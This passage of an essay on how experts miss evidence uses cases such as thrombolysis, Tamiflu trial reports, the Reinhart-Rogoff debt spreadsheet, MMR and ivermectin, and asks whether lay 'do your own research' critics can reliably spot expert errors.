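Experts were slow to recommend thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve the clot that causes a heart attack. It took 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that the drugs worked for more than half the experts to recommend them, even for limited uses. Seven years after the pooled trials had shown a reduction in deaths of about 20% (P < 0.001), 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years, including six after someone had published a pooled analysis. Experts also overlooked dangerous treatments, including one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat that increased deaths in pooled trials.

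The length of these delays depends on the date we count from. If researchers retest the accumulated data on a useless drug after each of ten equal-sized trials, they will find a significant result at the 5% level at least once about 19% of the time. So a cautious expert had some reason to wait past the first significant result. That doesn't justify waiting after a result with P below 0.001. It also doesn't justify the 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine*, which said that researchers had not established the benefits of thrombolysis, five years after a leading journal had published a pooled analysis showing them.

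Iain Chalmers, the Cochrane founder who co-wrote the history (Thomas Chalmers worked on the 1992 paper), cited the textbook to a House of Lords committee. In February 1995 *The Sunday Times* put the story on its front page, and the textbook's editors defended themselves in the *Lancet*. The paper's larger effect was that its results became a standard argument for the Cochrane Collaboration, which was formally founded in 1993 to prepare systematic reviews of health care and keep them up to date.

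This case is a problem for both sides of the debate over deference. For years, the experts failed to recommend clot-dissolving drugs that could have saved lives. But a pooled analysis by specialists is what would have corrected them, and a patient who looked up a single trial would most likely have found an inconclusive one.

### Trial reports that the manufacturer kept

A review can only pool the results its authors can get. Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, shortens flu by hindering the virus's spread between cells. Before the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth. American, Australian and European agencies said it would reduce flu complications, and the US health department said it would cut hospital admissions and save lives.

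*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of the claims that Tamiflu reduces the complications of influenza to one 2003 paper. In that paper, Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the 1990s. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The FDA, which knew of the same trials, required the label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited Roche for claiming otherwise. But it never publicly challenged the other American agencies that made the claim.

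Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar belonged to the Cochrane team that reviewed flu drugs. The team's 2006 review accepted Kaiser's result. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the finding depended on trials nobody outside Roche could read, and the team asked the company for the data.

In October 2009 Roche declined to share the data because it had already given access to another group. It then offered the data under a contract that would have required the team to keep both the data and the contract secret. When the team refused, Roche announced in the *BMJ* in December that it would release "full study reports" on the ten trials within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, which were parts of the clinical study reports. A company writes these reports for regulators to set out a trial's plan, methods and results, and each can run to hundreds or thousands of pages.

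Over the next two years, Roche gave the team other reasons for withholding the rest. It questioned the team's independence, said the reviewers already had all they needed, and said that judging a drug's benefits and risks was the job of regulators. But the European Medicines Agency did not have the full reports for at least 15 trials either, apparently because it had not asked for them. An outsider would therefore also have been wrong to assume that the regulator had seen everything.

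According to MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*, the reviewers and the *BMJ* campaigned for four years to get the oseltamivir trial reports. The team obtained many pages from the European agency through a freedom of information request, and Roche eventually handed over the rest. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) drew on 46 trials of oseltamivir and a related drug, and more than 160,000 pages of reports.

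A companion paper in the *BMJ*, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), found that the drug shortened the time until adults' symptoms first eased by 16.8 hours but made no detectable difference to their hospital admissions. For every 1,000 adults treated, doctors diagnosed about 10 fewer cases of pneumonia, but no report described confirming the diagnoses with laboratory or other tests, and the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form for recording pneumonia. About 37 more of the 1,000 felt nauseous and 46 more vomited. Taken preventively, the drug cut the share of people who developed flu symptoms by 55%, though the reviewers found no evidence that it reduced transmission.

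The drug's defenders responded quickly. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, whose director was one of the reviewers, kept a dated list of the replies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on the day of publication that it still recommended the drug. Roche called the analysis flawed and later published a 69-page response. NICE thought the review was unlikely to change its recommendations, and England's chief medical officer defended the stockpile.

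Some of these objections were good. The trials mostly enrolled healthy people with mild illness outside hospital, and Nguyen-Van-Tam and two colleagues wrote in the *Lancet* that such trials were never large enough to show an effect on severe disease. If one adult in a hundred goes to hospital, a drug that prevents a third of admissions keeps only about three people in a thousand out of hospital, which is well within the review's margin of error. So the defenders were right that the review had not shown the drug to be useless against complications. But the agencies had told the public that the drug worked against complications, and had bought stockpiles partly for that reason.

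A second objection was about which patients to count. The Cochrane team included everyone in the trials, whether or not a test later confirmed flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later Roche-funded analysis that found a benefit of about a day in patients with confirmed flu and none in the others. The two results are consistent, because if two-thirds of the patients had flu and only they benefited, an average benefit of 16.8 hours across all patients means about 25 hours for those with flu. The 16.8-hour average is still the right estimate for a patient diagnosed without a test.

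For severely ill patients, the defenders relied on observational studies in which hospital patients who received the drug were less likely to die. Critics objected to the statistical methods of the largest study. A patient has to survive long enough to get a drug, so a careless comparison can make the drug seem to have caused that survival. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *BMJ*, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2014 that there must be a randomised trial in the next pandemic.

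Years later, REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe chest infections, randomly assigned critically ill patients with confirmed flu to oseltamivir or to no antiviral. Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* says that no randomised trial had tested the drug in intensive care patients before, and that doctors had extended results from less sick patients. According to *Does oseltamivir harm critically ill patients?*, from Communicable, a podcast for infectious disease specialists, the trial's monitoring board stopped the drug in adults on 13 March 2026 because both the five-day and ten-day courses had met the threshold for being worse than no drug. Monash University's *REMAP-CAP* page says that the drug appeared to increase deaths, and that Australian intensive care units were asked to pause its use in critically ill patients.

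Guidelines had recommended the opposite. The Skeptics Guide to Emergency Medicine's *What Have You Done for Me Lately* (August 2026) quoted then-current CDC advice to start the drug as soon as possible in hospital patients. It also quoted a WHO guideline that recommended the drug for severe flu and suggested considering ten days of treatment instead of five for critically ill patients.

The new trial's result applies to a narrow group, adults in intensive care. ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu “Pre-Release”* (2026) urged doctors to wait for the full paper and suggested that the drug may come too late for patients this ill. CIDRAP's *Oseltamivir cuts risk of flu-related ICU admission, shortens hospital stays in kids* describes an observational study that linked the drug to a 31% lower risk of intensive care in children. That study has the same weakness as the earlier ones, but it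 covers different patients at an earlier stage. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the drug helps those adults, but little reason to change one's mind about treating an otherwise healthy person with flu.

The Cochrane team and its critics spent years arguing over data on mildly ill people. Once released, the reports couldn't answer the question about the sickest patients, because nobody had that data.

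### A mistake in the analysis

In the last case, experts lacked the working files they needed to check the analysis. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) compared economic growth with government debt in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. It reported average growth of around 3% or 4% a year when debt was below 90% of national income, and −0.1% when debt was above that level. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in a conference issue, without its usual refereeing.

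The 90% threshold was published while governments were deciding how fast to cut the deficits left by the financial crisis. George Osborne, soon to be Britain's finance minister, cited it in 2010, and so did Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, in 2013. Experts never reached a consensus on it, and other economists objected from the start that slow growth could be causing high debt, because a country's debt rises relative to its income when its income stagnates.

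Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. Reinhart sent him the spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) reported three problems with it in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* A spreadsheet formula stopped five rows short, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also omitted several early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Finally, Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged each country's growth and then weighted every country equally, however many years it had spent above 90%.

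Ten countries had debt above 90% at some point.

| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth in those years | In the original average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | No |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | Yes |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | Yes |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | No |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | No |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | One year only, at −7.6% |
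| United States | 4 | −2.0% | Yes |

Average growth in the seven countries in the original calculation was about zero (a small copying error in the New Zealand figure accounts for the published −0.1%). A single bad year in New Zealand, 1951, counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Using all five New Zealand years raises the average to 1.4%. Adding the three missing countries brings it to 1.9%, and weighting countries by their number of years brings it to 2.2%, the figure that Herndon, Ash and Pollin reported. The spreadsheet error that left out the three countries made the news, but fixing it alone would have raised the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, far less than including the missing New Zealand years.

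Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once. They denied choosing years to suit their conclusion and said they had not yet checked the early New Zealand data when they wrote the paper. They defended weighting countries equally as a way to keep a few countries with long spells of high debt from dominating the average. That is a reasonable choice in principle, and with complete data it makes little difference (1.9% against 2.2%). They also pointed out that their original paper had reported median growth about one percentage point lower when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and that their later paper on long spells of high debt had found a gap of 1.2 points.

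That smaller gap remained in the corrected figures, with growth averaging 3.2% when debt was between 60% and 90% of national income and 2.2% when it was above 90%. Herndon, Ash and Pollin found no sudden drop at the threshold, since growth was 2.4% with debt between 90% and 120%. A difference of one percentage point a year is large if it lasts for decades, but the data don't establish that debt caused it. The four American years above 90% came straight after the Second World War, when the government was dismantling a war economy and output would have fallen whatever the debt was. The economist Arindrajit Dube found that a country's debt ratio was more closely related to its growth in the preceding years than in the following ones, as we would expect if slow growth raises debt.

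An outsider who had heard only about the spreadsheet error might have concluded that high debt was harmless, which is more than the correction showed. The correction removed the apparent sharp drop in growth at debt of 90% of GDP, along with the precise figure that politicians had quoted. It did not settle economists' older dispute about whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt.

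### How one reading becomes many opinions

The four cases lasted as long as they did partly because experts mostly learn from other experts. Sandman, a consultant, says that most of them haven't read the key research. He offers no data, but the oseltamivir case is an example. The health department, a CDC advisory committee, the Australian regulator and the European regulator all said that the drug prevented complications, and an outsider could easily count these as four independent opinions. If each was nine times as likely to endorse the drug if it worked as if it didn't, four independent readings of the evidence would have a combined likelihood ratio of 9⁴, or 6,561, but four repetitions of Kaiser's paper would have a ratio of at most 9. Because eight of the ten trials were unpublished, the ratio was probably much lower than 9.

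In *Expert Disagreement*, Sandman adds that second-hand experts are usually the last to change their minds when a consensus is wrong. Specialists notice the new evidence, while generalists go on teaching what they learned years ago. He also thinks that someone who already "knows" the answer from colleagues reads the supporting studies less critically, if at all, and is less likely to pursue an odd result. This may have happened to the textbook writers who ignored thrombolysis, and perhaps to Froggatt when he had second thoughts about sleeping position, though his doubts also had a statistical reason.

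Committees usually work from summaries, and an honest summary can still pass on a gap in its source material, as Cochrane's own 2006 review did. The choice of material can even determine the conclusion. CEBM lists a 2014 study which found that one could predict whether a review of flu drugs would be favourable just from the articles it cited. Another found that reviewers with financial ties to the industry were more likely to recommend the drugs.

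Unpublished results do more harm than results that experts overlook, because a diligent expert can find the overlooked ones. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes at least 13 trials of HIV drugs that had been unpublished for more than three years, at least nine of them with negative results. For one of the drugs, a high-impact journal had published a positive trial while two large negative trials remained unpublished. Someone who had read everything published about that drug would have been worse informed than someone who had only talked to researchers who knew about the unpublished trials.

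An outsider should give less weight to the number of experts who agree when some of them hold their opinion second-hand. When trials are missing, she should also give less weight to the available studies, though accounting for the missing trials usually shrinks the estimated benefit rather than reversing it.

### What has changed, and how common each failure is

Experts have fewer excuses than they once did for not having seen all the data. Cochrane and many others now publish thousands of systematic reviews. Since 2005, major journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, so there is at least a record of trials whose results are missing. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency announced that it would publish clinical study reports once it had decided on a drug. European regulators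 argued in Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, that the old secrecy could not last, though they worried about patients' privacy and poor reanalyses. The agency began publishing reports in 2016, stopped for most drugs in 2018, and started again in 2023. Since 2019, staff at the American Economic Association's journals have run authors' code before publication, which would probably have caught the copying error and would certainly have made the spreadsheet public.

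None of this works perfectly. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the American law and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

The four cases can't show how often experts miss evidence, because people remember them for going badly wrong. Reversal rates don't show it either, since some reversals come from evidence that wasn't available earlier. For example, doctors advised keeping peanuts away from babies until a new trial contradicted that advice. Separate estimates exist for each kind of failure, but none measures how often the resulting advice was wrong.

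Researchers seem to ignore most earlier studies. Robinson and Goodman (2011) looked at 1,523 trials that had earlier trials on the same question, and found that the typical report cited fewer than a quarter of them. Researchers may know of studies they don't cite, so this figure may overstate their ignorance, but it shows how seldom they compare a new result with all the earlier evidence when reporting it. The James Lind Library complained in 2009 that journals still didn't require this comparison.

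Reviews also age quickly. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews until new evidence appeared that would have changed their conclusions or noticeably changed the size of their estimates. Half reached that point within five and a half years. For 23 of them it took less than two years, and seven were out of date on the day they came out. An outsider can allow for this more easily than for the other failures, because a review shows its publication date.

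The best evidence on unpublished data comes from antidepressant trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. Still, every one of the 12 drugs beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues used all the data, so a doctor who relied on the journals would have been right that the drugs worked but would have overestimated how well.

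Mistakes in analysis are the hardest to count, because someone has to redo the work. Chang and Li (2015), two economists at US government agencies, tried to reproduce the main results of 67 papers from 13 respected economics journals. They reproduced 22 without help. After contacting the authors, they reproduced 29 of the 59 papers they could fairly attempt. When they failed, it was usually because the authors had not supplied their data or code. The study therefore measures how often other economists can check a result, but not how many of the unchecked results were wrong.

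## Whether outsiders can pick out the real errors

Some official advice is wrong at any given time, because experts overlook studies, rely on summaries and occasionally miscalculate. But to improve on the experts, a critic must distinguish that advice from sound advice that only looks wrong. People who disagree about how much to defer to experts often disagree about whether outsiders can do this.

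Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An outsider studies them all and objects to 60 of the wrong ones, a good result for someone without training. She also objects to 180, or 20%, of the 900 sound ones, so only 25% of her 240 objections are right. If she still objected to 60 wrong recommendations but to only 45, or 5%, of the sound ones, 57% of her 105 objections would be right.

The result depends heavily on how many errors there are. The table gives the share of her objections that are right if she always catches 60% of the errors.

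| Share of advice that is wrong | She objects to 20% of sound advice | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 39% | 76% |
| 10% | 25% | 57% | 87% |
| 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 40% | 67% | 89% | 98% |

Halving her false alarms would make her objections more reliable than catching every error would. If she caught all 100 errors but still objected to a fifth of the sound advice, 100 of her 280 objections, or 36%, would be right. If she still caught only 60 errors but objected to half as much sound advice, 60 of her 150 objections, or 40%, would be right. An outsider who wants her objections to be right more often should therefore spend most of her effort trying to disprove them.

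Objections that are right a quarter of the time are still useful to someone who can check them. A researcher who investigated all 240 objections would find 60% of the errors by checking 24% of the advice. But a patient who acted on every objection would reject 180 sound recommendations to avoid 60 bad ones. Similarly, the layperson who overrode the experts only when she felt surest scored lower than she would have by always deferring.

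### The case for doing your own research

The best-known advocate of checking for yourself is Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Kennedy advises parents to ‘do your own research’ on vaccines* describes an interview in the spring of 2025 in which a woman asked how he would advise a new parent about vaccine safety. Kennedy answered that parents in a democracy have a responsibility to look into it, as they do with food and baby strollers. He went further that summer, telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that "we need to stop trusting the experts". He said that trusting experts is a feature of religion and totalitarianism, and that it is "one of the burdens of citizenship to do our own research".

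Kennedy could find some support in past expert mistakes. Parents who followed the standard baby books of the 1960s put their children to sleep in the more dangerous position. A graduate student found the faults in the research on government debt, and a paediatrician's question started the long search for the missing flu drug trials. A parent also cares more about her own child than any official does, and she has to live with the results of the decision.

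Neil Levy, a philosopher who is generally against lay research, adds several more points in its favour in *Do your own research!* (2022). He notes that real conspiracies exist, and that experts who depend on officials for access may be slow to expose them. Experts may also leave out people who know something important, such as indigenous people with long experience of managing land. AIDS activists learned the language of virology so that researchers would listen to them, and used it to make research cover more of the people who had the disease. Even a bad objection can be useful, because specialists sometimes have to fill a gap in their theory to answer it.

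These are good reasons for some people to investigate, but they don't justify Kennedy's claim that we should stop trusting experts. Boyd (2025) replies in *Must Democratic Citizens Think for Themselves?* that science would be impossible if researchers trusted nobody else's results. A parent who looks into vaccines will also have to rely on what other people have written, so she still has to decide whom to trust.

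Choosing a stroller is a poor comparison for judging a vaccine's safety. A parent can check in a shop whether a stroller's wheels stick, but she can't learn from her own child whether a vaccine harms one child in 100,000. Even with the stroller, she relies on other people's testing to know that the frame won't collapse.

### What study does to knowledge and understanding

People who reject the official account often work harder on the question than people who accept it. Levy cites research on online groups that opposed mask rules during the pandemic. Members analysed infection figures by county and held tutorials on how to do it, and some groups banned links to outsiders' interpretations.

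Levy thinks this effort helps explain why they go wrong. He distinguishes deep research, in which people try to weigh the evidence themselves, from shallow research, in which they find out whom to believe by reading reliable sources written for the public. He recommends shallow research to everyone. Deep research is risky because expertise is so narrow that a specialist in one branch of neuroscience may be unable to judge work in another. A layperson who tries it may end up with a false belief, or may keep a true belief but lose her justification for it because she now knows of a dozen objections that she can't answer.

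She will probably still understand the subject better. Someone who reads for months about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concludes that the government was involved may be able to explain the official account, including why the hijackers chose those flights, better than most people who believe it. Levy also cites the psychologist Dan Kahan's finding that people on the American right who think climate change isn't a serious problem tend to know more about how it works than those who think it is.

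Levy proposes that laypeople study the evidence to understand it, without expecting to find out whether the experts are right. Levy calls this exploratory inquiry. When pupils test Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, they often get the wrong result. They learn something from the exercise, and nobody concludes that the law is false. Similarly, a layperson who can't confirm the official account should usually assume that her own inquiry went wrong and try again.

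Someone who always blamed herself would never discover a real error. Levy accepts this and says enough failures of different kinds can count against the experts, but he doubts that anyone can say how many. The screening figures allow a rough answer. The outsider who objects to 60% of wrong advice and 20% of sound advice is three times as likely to object when the advice is wrong, so her objection has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 90% of advice is right, her first objection should lower her confidence in a recommendation to 75%. A second, independent objection would lower it to 50%, and a third to 25%.

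But her second and third objections will seldom be independent of the first. If she misunderstands how trials handle patients who drop out, she may wrongly see the same fault in five trials. She can get more independent objections by asking people whose skills and biases differ from hers, as Levy recommends.

Levy claims that relying on yourself rarely works better than relying even on unreliable authorities. He gives no measurements, and the arithmetic doesn't support such a general claim. If experts were wrong 30% of the time, this outsider's objections would be right 56% of the time, and she would do better by acting on her objections than by deferring to the experts. His advice is much better where experts are wrong 10% of the time, if outsiders raise as many false alarms as he supposes.

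### Why beginners overrate their research

Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) examined the slogan in *Do Your Own Research*. The earliest use they know of is by Milton William Cooper, an American radio broadcaster who believed a secret world government was helping aliens enslave humanity. Cooper told his audience to believe nothing until they had proved it by their own research.

Ballantyne and colleagues argue that research is competent only if its methods would give the right answer often enough and the researcher isn't ignoring a reason to doubt them. Someone who sees drops on her window and concludes that it's raining has done poor research if she knows that a neighbour's sprinkler often hits the glass. If she has never heard of the sprinkler, she isn't being irresponsible, but she will still often be wrong. Many laypeople who read medical studies are in this second position, because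 they don't know what else could have produced the result.

People also stop looking too soon. Most people feel ready to judge a coin that lands heads five times out of five, but not one that lands heads three times out of five. Yet a fair coin lands heads every time in about one of every 32 sets of five flips, and someone who reads dozens of small studies will come across chance results like that.

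A little experience can make beginners overconfident. In an experiment by Sanchez and Dunning, participants diagnosed fictional patients from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. They were cautious at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy. With more feedback, they became somewhat less overconfident. People who research vaccines at home may never get that feedback, because nobody tells them which of their conclusions were wrong.

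More effort doesn't necessarily help. In the nineteenth century Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts, but amateurs have gone on looking for one, some for decades. Ballantyne and colleagues recommend asking "Am I competent enough to do this?" before starting, and getting training or deferring if not. Beginners may be too confident to answer that question well, so a test with known answers would be a better guide. For example, a layperson could judge ten old trials whose results later research has confirmed or overturned, then check those judgments against the later research.

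Ballantyne and colleagues point out that professional researchers also generalise from small samples and look for evidence that confirms what they think. But professionals have colleagues who try to find their mistakes, while a group that bans outside interpretations prevents this kind of checking.

### What happens when people search online

Many people do their research with a search engine. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested whether searching helps people recognise false news. Six professional fact-checkers judged each of a set of popular recent articles. Members of the public then rated the same articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine.

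In two of the five experiments, researchers randomly chose which people to tell to search. In the other three, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table gives the change in the percentage of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
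| 2 | Before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Before and after searching, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after searching, articles on Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with a record of their searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to false. The before-and-after experiments had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. The two randomised experiments don't have that weakness, and searching increased belief in false articles in those too.

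Searching also raised belief in true articles, though the increases in experiments 2 and 4 were small enough to be due to chance. Whether searching does more good than harm therefore depends on how many of the articles people look up are true. If nine in ten are true, the figures from the second experiment imply that searching produces about one more correct belief than mistaken belief for every 100 articles. If half are false, it produces two or three more mistaken beliefs than correct ones. Someone who mainly looks up startling claims about vaccines should expect less benefit from searching than someone who checks ordinary news, because more of the startling claims are false.

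The fifth experiment, with 1,677 people, offers a likely explanation. Software recorded the searchers' Google results. Searchers whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely than non-searchers to believe the false articles, while those who got only very reliable sites were not. The searchers' own choices affected their results, so this comparison can't prove that the unreliable sites caused the belief.

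The results depended on the search terms. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article said that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included that phrase returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. Hardly anyone uses the phrase except the people who spread the claim, so a search for it mostly finds their pages. A reader can avoid this fairly easily by describing the subject in neutral words.

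Searching doesn't always mislead people. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they had doubted the videos from the start, and there may have been plenty of corrections to find. Ballantyne and colleagues also report that training, including school programmes that teach students to identify trustworthy sources online, can reliably improve people's skills.

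### Confidence among people who reject the consensus

People who wrongly reject a consensus do more harm when they don't realize they are guessing. Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues*, compared what people knew with what they thought they knew on seven scientific issues, and looked at attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines and precautions. The strongest opponents of the consensus scored lowest on knowledge tests but rated their own knowledge highest. PsyPost (2022) reports that Light and colleagues doubt information campaigns will persuade people who think they already know everything about the subject.

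This is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way, since someone committed to a position may claim to know a lot to defend it. Overconfidence is also not confined to critics of science. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, link unjustified confidence to extreme attitudes in general. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports the opposite result on two issues. People who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists that genetically modified food is safe and that humans are warming the climate.

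Since confidence is such a poor sign of being right, an outsider who feels sure she has found an error should look for a test that doesn't depend on that feeling.

### Two challenges that failed

In a 1998 *Lancet* paper, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, and suggested a possible link with the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Parents of most of the children connected the first symptoms with the vaccine. Twelve cases with no comparison group were very weak evidence. Almost every British child had the vaccine at around the age when parents first notice autism, so some would have developed symptoms soon afterwards even if the vaccine was harmless.

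Researchers could test the claim by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019) used national registers of vaccinations and diagnoses to follow 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. Doctors diagnosed 6,517 of them with autism. The rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (uncertainty range 0.85 to 1.02). An earlier Danish study of 537,303 different children, by some of the same researchers, found a similar result.

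Allowing only for chance, a result like this is about 200 times as likely if the vaccine has no effect as if it raises the rate of autism by 10%, and about a million times as likely as if it raises the rate by 20%. But bias matters more than chance in a study this large. Parents who worry about a child's development may put off the vaccine, which would make it look safer than it is. The researchers adjusted for known risk factors, including autism in siblings, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

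At the top of the range, a ratio of 1.02, the vaccine would account for at most about 130 cases, or about one for every 5,000 vaccinated children. The data can't rule out an effect that small.

Some people replied that the vaccine might harm only a susceptible minority. Hviid and colleagues found no clear increase in autism among vaccinated children with an autistic brother or sister, but there were so few of these children that the plausible range for the relative risk ran from 0.71 to 1.87. The study therefore can't rule out harm to this small group, though nothing in its data supports the idea. Someone looking for a striking number could also be misled by the statistically significant finding that vaccinated girls had a 21% lower rate of autism than unvaccinated girls. Hardly anyone thinks the vaccine protects girls from autism, because researchers who compare many subgroups will usually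 find a few differences by chance.

The journalist Brian Deer checked the children's medical records and reported in the *BMJ* in 2011 that five of the 12 had earlier developmental concerns on file, although the paper described all 12 as previously normal. The *Lancet* had retracted the paper the year before, and Wakefield lost his licence to practise. The claim has persisted despite the retraction. According to *RFK Jr.’s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (2026), by FactCheck.org, Kennedy was still misrepresenting the science on autism and vaccination in August 2026, and he has changed some official advice on vaccines.

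The case of ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, is harder, because a careful outsider could have followed good advice and still gone wrong. In March 2021 the World Health Organization said that doctors should give it for Covid-19 only in trials. The drug's supporters thought this was a deadly mistake, and they had trial evidence as well as anecdotes. Bryant and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 randomised trials with 2,438 patients and found that ivermectin cut the risk of death by 62% (95% confidence interval 27% to 81%).

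A preprint (a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed) from Egypt reported one of the most favourable trials, with about 90% fewer deaths. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed that parts of the text seemed to come from elsewhere, and opened the patient data file by guessing its password, 1234. According to the file, some patients had died before the trial began. Nick Brown, a data analyst, found that at least 79 of the records looked like copies of others. The website hosting the preprint withdrew it in July 2021.

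Another team that had found a survival benefit redid its pooled analysis without the suspect and weakest trials, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Larger trials followed, including the TOGETHER trial in Brazil, where 14.7% of 679 patients on ivermectin went to hospital or had a long stay in an emergency department, compared with 16.3% of 679 on placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance. A small benefit is still possible, but not one close to a 62% cut in deaths.

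In both cases, people who checked the primary data exposed the false exception, and neither Deer nor Lawrence was a specialist in the disease. They succeeded because they asked questions with clear answers, such as whether a child's records matched the published description or whether a patient had died before the trial began. An honest trial almost never contains dozens of copied patient records. If such copies turn up in half of all corrupt data sets and one in a thousand sound ones, finding them has a likelihood ratio of 500 in favor of corruption. Few laypeople's opinions about whether a drug works would be nearly as strong evidence.

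Outsiders' successes with the debt spreadsheet and the Bank of Japan look similar, so outsiders may be much better at spotting a wrong number or a missing trial than at judging a whole body of evidence.

Checking data can also make a mediocre critic much more reliable. Suppose the outsider with 240 objections tests each one against the underlying records, and 80% of her correct objections pass but only 5% of her mistaken ones do. She keeps 48 correct objections and 9 mistaken ones, so 84% of the remaining objections are right. The figures are invented, but they show why a strict second test helps much more than feeling more certain.

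### The record of contrarians

Some people may have a talent for finding experts' mistakes. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* compares the people he has heard praised as "correct contrarians" to venture capitalists, who back many new companies and expect most of them to fail. He thinks their bold guesses are right more often than chance, but not most of the time. The outsider with 240 objections fits this description, because 25% of her objections are right, compared with 10% for random objections.

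Lewis concludes that a good contrarian's objection should lower confidence in the consensus without reversing it, even in the contrarian's own mind.

The comparison works better for research than for medical decisions. An investor can lose only the money she puts in, and one great success can pay for many failures. Someone who spends a year on an unlikely theory is in much the same position. A parent who refuses a measles vaccine because of an unlikely theory risks her child's life, and usually has little to gain even if the theory is right. Yudkowsky's decision to hang up lightbulbs for his wife was more like the investor's bet.

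Lewis's remark is only an impression, since he doesn't name the contrarians or count their successes, and it probably overstates their skill. In a footnote, he credits the philosopher Will MacAskill with pointing out that many contrarians with good records may just have been lucky. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten bold claims, and each claim has a 10% chance of being right. About 13 of those people will get four or more right by luck alone. They will attract attention, but if they each make ten more claims, they will probably average about one right.

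For a proper record, critics would write down their objections in advance, with a probability for each, and list the recommendations they had examined and accepted. Without that list, nobody could calculate their rate of false alarms. Other people would then decide, by rules set beforehand, whether later trials had borne out each objection, and would publish the results for every critic who took part, including those who dropped out. Nobody seems to have kept such a record for critics of official advice.

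Judging one critic's accuracy would take many resolved objections. If she is right 25% of the time, about 50 would be enough to show that she falls well short of half. If she is right 57% of the time, she would need about 200 to have an even chance of showing that she beats a coin toss. Few people object to that many recommendations, and the trials that settle the objections can take years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by pooling many critics' objections and sorting them by type, such as claims that data are faulty, that studies are missing or that a treatment doesn't work.

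## When official advice and expert opinion disagree

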